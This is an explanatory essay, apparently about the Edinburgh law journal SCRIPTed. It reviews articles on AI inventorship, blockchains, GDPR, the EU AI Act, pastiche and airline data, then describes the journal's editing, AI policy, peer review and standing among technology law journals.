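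On the main question, the courts agreed with Basheer's fictional judge. They did not adopt Fraser's proposals for machines that invent alone, and the Supreme Court in London held that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to a patent. But it said the outcome might well have been different if he had named himself as inventor and described DABUS as a tool. American practice is now similar. Under guidance from November 2025, examiners apply the usual test of whether a human conceived the invention, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position*. Maverix, who supplied only a problem, would probably fail that test.

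This approach depends on applicants telling the truth, because a patent office has no reliable way to find out how someone made an invention. Fraser noticed this in 2016 and suggested that applicants be required to disclose their method. AI systems can now carry out long research tasks with little supervision, which makes her suggestion more useful than it was then.

### Blockchains, security teams and borders

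The December 2016 issue also contained Alan Cunningham's attack on "crypto-law", the belief that software can take over much of what law does. A blockchain is a record synchronised across many computers, so no single institution controls it. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, can also store programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment on a set date. Cunningham traced the enthusiasm for these systems to distrust of other people and, as users detach themselves from their identities, to a "fear of the body itself". He thought law depended on trust and on physical people, so blockchains could at best process legal data more efficiently.

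An incident from the same year supports him. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran on Ethereum and took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The code had run as written, but most users agreed to alter the record and return the money, a judgement about fairness that the software could not make. Cunningham's psychological claim is harder to test, since many people bought cryptocurrency simply to get rich. Ordinary law now also covers some of the technology, and a British statute of 2025 confirmed that digital assets can be property.

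Andrew Cormack wrote in the same issue that protecting personal data can require processing more of it. When attackers break into a network, the security team reads logs of who connected to what, and it may send some of them to other victims. These logs contain personal data. National laws ranged from encouraging this work to prohibiting it.

Cormack found a common answer in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union had just adopted. An organisation may process personal data for a legitimate interest if it needs to do so and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. The preamble gives network security as an example. Cormack built a framework for weighing the benefit of each security measure against its effect on individuals, and applied it to detecting attacks, notifying victims and sharing information. Under a test like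 this, a team could easily justify warning someone that their computer is infected but would struggle to justify giving another organisation everyone's browsing records.

The legitimate-interests test still applies, but public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks and need another legal basis. In 2025 the United Kingdom added network security to its version as an example of a legitimate interest and kept the balancing exercise.

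Fraser's second piece in the issue analysed data localisation laws, which make companies keep certain data inside a country. Governments passed more of them after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Fraser warned that the laws could split the internet along national lines and so threaten the rights and economic benefits they were meant to secure. Her example was Russia's law, which Russia had used to block the networking site LinkedIn a month before the issue appeared. The trend has continued, and since April 2025 even the United States, long a critic of such laws, has restricted transfers of bulk sensitive data to China and several other countries.

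### Who answers for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model such as GPT-4 usually passes through several firms before it affects anyone, and if it causes harm, each firm can blame another. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) sorted these firms into four roles and set out what the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires of each. The table adds the dates on which these duties apply under current law.

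| Role | Example | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model provider | A laboratory that releases a large language model | Document the model, summarise its training data and inform the firms that build on it | Since August 2025 |
| Fine-tuner | A start-up that trains the model further to give legal advice | The same duties for its own changes, if it counts as the provider of a new model | Since August 2025 |
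| Integrator | A software firm that builds the model into a tool for screening job applicants | Manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Deployer | An employer that uses the tool | Follow the instructions, supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates as for the integrator |

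The duties of integrators and deployers in the table are those for high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment tools.

Teichmann defended this division with four principles, under which a duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, profits from the system and is able to act. In the recruitment example, the laboratory can test whether its model tends to produce biased text, but only the employer knows who is applying and can have a person check the rejections.

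The principles are less helpful when they conflict. A laboratory that gives its model away loses control over how people use it, but it may still understand the model better than anyone else. Teichmann used the loss of control to explain why the Act is more lenient towards open models, but did not say why control should count for more than capability.

He also called for urgent guidance on when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission had issued such guidance on 18 July 2025, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The Commission's main criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the fine-tuner would need more than 10^25, far beyond the means of most start-ups.

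Teichmann had suggested judging a change by how much it alters the model's behaviour, or by whether the new use is high-risk. Firms would find these tests harder to apply, but they would catch some changes that the Commission's criterion misses, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study that takes the guidelines into account, still finds loopholes around fine-tuning.

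Teichmann also described the Act as requiring model providers to have a policy on "EU data laws", but the provision he cited is about copyright. He relied on a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove what caused their loss, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Victims will have to use national law and the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

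The largest change came a month after the article appeared, when the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the dates in the table, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Teichmann had discussed the package when it was still a proposal. He welcomed simpler rules but opposed a blanket delay, preferring that officials finish the technical standards sooner.

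The duties of model providers stayed in force, so for more than a year providers must supply documentation to firms that do not yet have to use it in a risk assessment. This weakens Teichmann's description of a chain in which each firm checks the one before it.

### Pastiche after Pelham II

European copyright law lets people use parts of a protected work without permission for caricature, parody or pastiche, but the exact meaning of pastiche was unclear for years. The Court of Justice of the European Union defined it on 14 April 2026, in a dispute over two seconds of music that had been in the German courts since 2004. The producers of "Nur mir", a 1997 song performed by Sabrina Setlur, had sampled a rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977). The European Commission's IP Helpdesk covered the ruling in *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026).

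Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, takes a four-part test for pastiche from Andrés Guadamuz, the journal's former technical editor. A pastiche evokes an existing work, differs from it noticeably, uses some of its protected elements and enters into a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue may be a tribute, an open imitation of style or a criticism, and it need not be funny. The creator need not have intended a pastiche, as long as someone who knows the original would recognise it as one. Guadamuz had written in TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* that this "may have substantial implications for the outputs of generative AI".

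In 2025, for example, ChatGPT users made large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Copyright does not protect a style, so many of these pictures need no copyright exception. If one contains protected elements, such as a recognisable character, Migliore thinks it might still be lawful as a pastiche. A picture that the model has memorised and simply reproduces would not qualify, because it does not enter into a dialogue with the original work.

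Migliore expects the main limit to come from the three-step test, which the court did not mention. The test allows an exception only in certain special cases, and only if it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. One picture made for a friend is unlikely to take work from an illustrator, but a commercial service that sells millions of substitutes for commissioned illustrations might, and she thinks it could lose the protection of the exception.

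Migliore also worries that a user may not know the work that the output evokes. The judgment largely resolves this concern, because its test is based on a person familiar with the original and does not depend on what the user had in mind. It is less clear whether there can be any dialogue when neither the user nor the software was trying to refer to anything.

The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) calls the ruling a patchwork of standards from earlier cases, with passages that could support very different readings. Migliore wrote that the ruling had ended the litigation, but the British Copyright Council pointed out in *Pastiche* that the German Federal Court of Justice still had to apply the definition of pastiche to the song. British law has its own pastiche exception, copied from the European one, but British courts no longer have to follow new CJEU rulings.

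### What airlines know about their passengers

Gorecka (2026), in *The Data Landscape of Aviation*, applies competition law to personal data. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Airlines and booking firms gather large amounts of data, and Gorecka argues that loyalty schemes, personalised prices and mandatory data sharing can strengthen their market power while weakening privacy. Passengers often have few airlines to choose from, so a dominant airline could impose unfair data terms on them, much as it could overcharge them. Djojosugito and Wasden (2026), in *Editorial Introduction*, take Gorecka's paper to show that privacy is both a legal duty and something on which airlines compete.

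The case law supports part of this argument. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider a GDPR breach when deciding whether a company has abused its dominance, provided that the authority cooperates with the data protection authorities. A breach is not automatically an abuse, however, and the authority must first prove dominance. That may be possible for an airline that controls most flights from one airport and much harder for one with rivals on every route. Christopher Marsden noted the same limit in 2007, when he asked what competition law could do about internet providers that were not dominant.

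The GDPR applies to airlines of every size, but other protection is patchy. European consumer law requires online sellers to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. This rule does not cover passenger transport, including airline tickets.

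## How the journal is edited now and its standing among technology law journals

In 2012 Guadamuz treated the journal's survival as an open question. Four years later Edinburgh Law School agreed to keep funding it, as Dove and McMillan (2016) reported in *Looking Back, Looking Forward*. That year the editors also redesigned the website, appointed a book reviews editor and started a blog for ideas that were not ready for peer review. Visits rose by 75% after the redesign.

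### Changes since 2016

According to SCRIPTed's former website, the editors later began posting articles and analysis pieces as they were finished, then collecting them into two to four issues a year. This suits a journal that often covers recent rulings. The journal now promises at least two issues a year, in June and December, and its current site no longer mentions rolling publication. Edinburgh Law School's *SCRIPTed* page still lists three issues a year.

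On 28 January 2019 the journal marked its fifteenth anniversary with an afternoon of talks, which Vrakas and Broderick (2019) described in their *Anniversary conference report*. Guadamuz showed the audience a series of pictures, all but the last made by a machine, and asked which ones were machine-made. Annie Sorbie, an Edinburgh lecturer, discussed the first genome-edited babies.

Burkhard Schafer predicted that AI search tools would weaken lawyers' monopoly on legal knowledge without ending the profession, because new precedents come from creative and unusual thinking. He also expected companies that hold legal data, such as LexisNexis, to end up with all the power, leaving open-access journals as the only form of access to justice. That second prediction goes too far, because anyone can read most important British judgments for free on public websites, and someone with a legal problem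 usually needs the law itself, or a lawyer, more than a journal article.

The pandemic made the editors' work harder. Atabey, Scarff and Erdoğan (2021) wrote in their *Editorial* that they had taken over "in times of uncertainty". Their volume had only one issue, of 98 pages, but they did not attribute its size to the pandemic.

In the summer of 2025, the editors moved every back issue to a new website with the help of two postgraduate interns (Dishev and González-Márquez, *Editorial Introduction*, 2025). Edinburgh Diamond, the university library's service for diamond open-access books and journals, hosts the site. The service began in 2009 and grew after a relaunch in 2021, according to Copim's *Edinburgh Diamond*. It is free for staff and students, and students lead almost half of its journals, according to *Facilitating Student-led Diamond Open Access Publishing in the Library*. The new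 site runs on Open Journal Systems. Guadamuz had earlier chosen WordPress over specialised programs of this kind.

Edinburgh Diamond provides publishing services, and the editors still govern the journal. Authors used to email their manuscripts to the editors. The main benefit of the new system is probably continuity, because it keeps submissions and reviews in one place where the next team can find them. SCRIPTed's *Journal Policies* list several archives that preserve the articles, including the National Library of Scotland and two networks, LOCKSS and CLOCKSS, that store copies at many libraries.

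SCRIPTed has published 58 issues, counting the 57 listed in its *Archives* in March 2026 and the June issue. The new home page's figure of "more than forty issues" is true but out of date. The journal published its first 16 issues in four years and the other 42 over more than eighteen years.

### Who runs it

The Editor-in-Chief, Rania Djojosugito, is a fourth-year doctoral student. The two Managing Editors, Aubrey Wasden and Jakub Suchnicki, are in their second year. SCRIPTed's *Editorial Team* page lists eleven master's students as Assistant Editors for 2026/27. Five are studying intellectual property law, and none lists medical law as a programme, although the journal covers it.

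Three academics from the SCRIPT Centre, Amandine Léonard, Jane Cornwell and Morshed Mannan, form a Supervisory Board, which the editors "may consult" about how the journal runs, including peer review. Academics used to be involved more regularly. Under the rules on the former website, the Managing Editor passed each article to a Supervising Editor, who chose the Assistant Editor to handle it. Under the present rules, an article can be published without any academic at Edinburgh reading it, so the journal depends more on its outside reviewers.

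### From upload to publication

To submit an article, an author registers on the journal's website, enters a title, keywords and an abstract of up to 250 words, and uploads the text as a Word file in the journal's template. The author can then log in at any time to check its progress.

The Editor-in-Chief and Managing Editor read each submission first and can reject it if it falls outside the journal's scope or is clearly too weak. Otherwise it goes to an Assistant Editor, and normally two independent experts then review it double-blind. According to SCRIPTed's *Peer Review Process*, the reviewers consider matters such as originality, clarity and how well the submission uses the existing literature.

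The journal can accept the article, ask for minor or major revisions, or decline it. If it asks for revisions, the lecturer receives the reviewers' anonymous comments and must explain how she dealt with each point when she returns the article. The editors may judge the new version themselves or send it back to a reviewer. They then copyedit it, and normally ask her to approve any substantive change. The published procedure sets no time limit for any of these steps.

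The lecturer may also post a draft online before the journal publishes it. Under the former rules, the journal rejected manuscripts already on public websites such as SSRN, where many legal scholars post drafts. The new policy is better for readers, but it weakens double-blind review, because a reviewer who searches for the title may find the author's name.

Shorter pieces get less rigorous review. One independent expert normally reviews a comment on a case or a new statute, and the senior editors assess book reviews and conference reports themselves. This is reasonable for a book review, which offers one reader's opinion, but a case comment that gets the ruling wrong can mislead people, and a single reviewer may miss the mistake.

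Analysis pieces now receive the same review as full articles. Previously one person read them, usually a member of the editorial board or someone else at Edinburgh Law School, and the editors looked outside the school only when nobody there knew the subject. Older pieces such as Koepsell's on robots and companionship therefore appeared in a category with less demanding review, at least under the rules on the former website.

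### The rules on generative AI

SCRIPTed's *AI Policy* allows authors to use generative AI to improve their language, help with coding or data analysis, make diagrams and support background research. They may not use it to fabricate evidence or replace their own legal reasoning, and they may not name it as an author. If they use it for anything beyond routine spelling, grammar or formatting, they must say which tool they used, what they used it for and how much they used it. The editors may reject a manuscript that contains invented references.

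The most difficult rule permits AI for background research "but not generating ideas". An author might ask a chatbot which courts have ruled on Thaler's DABUS applications, and it might list the refusals and add that a German court accepted an application naming Thaler himself. The author might then notice that the wording of a form may matter more than any theory of invention, and build an article on that. The author would have asked for background research but received most of the idea. A human research assistant might have given the same help, and the author would have thanked them in a footnote.

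The rule also gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI. Declaring that a chatbot suggested a good counter-argument means admitting a breach, and keeping quiet carries little risk because nobody can tell from a finished article where an idea came from. There is a decent case for the rule, since chatbots tend to offer similar arguments to everyone who asks and a journal has good reason to want different ones. But the policy separately forbids authors to let AI replace their own analysis. That prohibition, together with a duty to declare any borrowed idea, would protect originality without penalising authors who disclose what they borrowed.

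Reviewers should not upload manuscripts to AI systems or rely on AI to judge them, though they may use it to draft or edit their reports. These rules conflict in practice, because a reviewer who pastes a draft report into an AI system will usually reveal what the unpublished article argues.

Assistant Editors may not use generative AI for any of their editorial work. The policy's main reason is confidentiality, which explains a ban on uploading manuscripts but hardly a ban on getting help with a reminder to a late reviewer. A total ban is simple, though, and a master's student working as an Assistant Editor doesn't have to decide what is confidential. The policy sets no rule for the Editor-in-Chief and Managing Editors' own use of AI, even though they screen every submission and are the only people who assess book reviews.

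### The case against student editors

Richard Posner, an American judge and law professor, attacked student-edited law reviews in 2004, the year SCRIPTed began. He repeated the usual complaint that student editors were inexperienced, and added that they were especially bad at judging work that drew on other disciplines. Critics also complain that student editors leave just as they have learned the job.

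Defenders of student editing answer that students do a great deal of careful unpaid work and learn from it. Downey and McMillan (2015), two of SCRIPTed's own editors, called running the journal "something of a teaching exercise" in *News from SCRIPTed*. Students may also be more open to unknown authors and odd subjects. These are real advantages, but the learning mostly benefits the students and does little for an author whose article a beginner has misjudged.

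Outside review addresses much of the complaint about inexperience. An Assistant Editor does not have to judge an argument about patents, because two people who know patent law will advise on it. But students still do the first screening, and no expert sees the papers they reject. Students also have to find suitable reviewers and decide what to do when the two disagree. This is harder for interdisciplinary work. In 2021, for example, SCRIPTed published Marc Mölders's study of COMPAS and the PSA, two computer scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A student may not know who could assess both the scores and how courts use them.

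SCRIPTed's editors change often, including the senior ones. None of the seven Assistant Editors whom Djojosugito and Wasden thanked in June 2026 is on the list for 2026/27. Laura Downey stepped down as Editor-in-Chief at the end of 2015, and Catriona McMillan, Edward Dove and Jiahong Chen then held the post in turn, with Chen taking over for 2018.

The journal has dealt with turnover by promoting from within and keeping a few people for longer. McMillan, Dove and Chen had all been Managing Editor before they took charge. Dove and Chen noted in their 2017 *Editorial* that the three Supervising Editors would stay while the student team changed. Guadamuz recalled in *Confessions of an open access editor* (TechnoLlama, 2012) that he stayed on as technical editor after his other ties to Edinburgh had ended. It also helps that doctoral students usually stay at a university longer than American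 law students spend on a review.

### Other technology law journals

SCRIPTed followed an earlier free online journal in its field, the *Journal of Information, Law and Technology* (JILT), which was based at Warwick and had been online since 1996. The *European Journal of Law and Technology* succeeded JILT in 2010. That year, a group of European academics also started JIPITEC, a journal of intellectual property, information technology and e-commerce law. The table compares these journals with an American student-edited review and a journal from the commercial publisher Elsevier.

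| Journal | First issue | Editors | Outside peer review | Cost and licence | Issues a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIPTed | 2004 | Postgraduate students | Two reviewers for articles | No fees; CC BY-NC-ND | At least 2 |
| *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* | 1988 | Law students | Not as a rule | Free to read online | Usually 2 |
| *Computer Law & Security Review* | 1985 | Academics | Yes | Subscription, or a fee from the author for open access under a Creative Commons licence | About 4 |
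| JILT | 1996 (ended 2009) | Academics | Yes | Free to read | Up to 3 |
| *European Journal of Law and Technology* | 2010 | Academics | Yes | No fees; Creative Commons | 2 or 3 |
| JIPITEC | 2010 | Academics | Yes | No fees; began with a German open licence | Usually 3 |

SCRIPTed differs from the other free European journals mainly in who edits it. A reader would notice little difference, and an author would go through much the same process. The licence SCRIPTed wrote for itself was less unusual then than it looks now, because JIPITEC also began with a less familiar licence, the Digital Peer Publishing Licence, which came out of a project backed by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

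The American model differs much more. Authors there send an article to many reviews at once and use an offer from one to hurry the others. Under its former guidelines, SCRIPTed refused anything under consideration elsewhere, because outside experts would otherwise spend hours on articles that then went to another journal. Student editors at American reviews also check footnotes against the sources. According to the same former guidelines, SCRIPTed's copy editor did not check whether citations were accurate, and the journal's current AI policy leaves that task to authors. This is a weakness now that chatbots can invent convincing references, because a reviewer will recognise only some of the fakes.

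A commercial journal has paid staff and often a bigger reputation. A University of Oregon blog post about rankings covered only journals from American law schools, but listed *Computer Law & Security Review* as a prominent omission that ranked first elsewhere. Commercial publishers also tend to tell authors more about their chances of acceptance. For example, on the *About this journal* page for the *International Review of Law, Computers & Technology*, Informa Healthcare explains how it measures the acceptance rate and the time from acceptance to publication. SCRIPTed, however, gives an author without a research grant free open access, for which *Computer Law & Security Review* normally charges a fee.

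### Indexes, rankings and readers

ISSN Portal's *SCRIPT-ed* (2005), the journal's entry in the international register of periodicals, lists several services that index it. They include the Directory of Open Access Journals, which checks a journal's policies before listing it, and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. The entry does not list Scopus or Web of Science, the databases behind the best-known citation measures. Indexing helps people find an article but is little indication of how many read it. The entry was last updated in December 2023 and still lists the journal as a quarterly.

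The strongest claim about the journal's rank dates from December 2016, when Dove and McMillan cited Washington and Lee University's law journal rankings, which are based on citation counts. Among online, peer-reviewed law journals, SCRIPTed ranked tenth in the world and second in the United Kingdom. It ranked first among those on information technology and second among those on intellectual property. These were good results for a journal run by volunteers, but the comparison left out most American law reviews because they are not peer-reviewed.

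The university has since narrowed its rankings. The edition released on 15 July 2026 ranks only the top 400 American journals and the top 100 from other countries, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *Washington and Lee 2025 Law Journal Rankings* (2026). That edition covers 2021 to 2025. SCRIPTed published only one issue in 2021, which left fewer articles to cite.

A free online journal can rank highly. Washington and Lee University, which helps run the open-access *German Law Journal*, reports that the journal ranks first in Google Scholar's categories for international and European law. The university has an interest in promoting the journal, but Google produces the ranking.

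Individual articles give a better idea of who uses SCRIPTed. A page of its former website, *Volume 18* (2021), listed Fraser's article on computers as inventors among the month's most popular, and Schafer's 2016 editorial has appeared on course syllabuses. Neither fact measures how many people read them. The same list included Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), which argues that Western technology companies repeat colonial patterns when they bring their AI systems to African countries. Oxford University Press published a version in *Imagining AI*, a 2023 collection on how different cultures see intelligent machines, so editors with no duty to promote SCRIPTed thought the article worth republishing.
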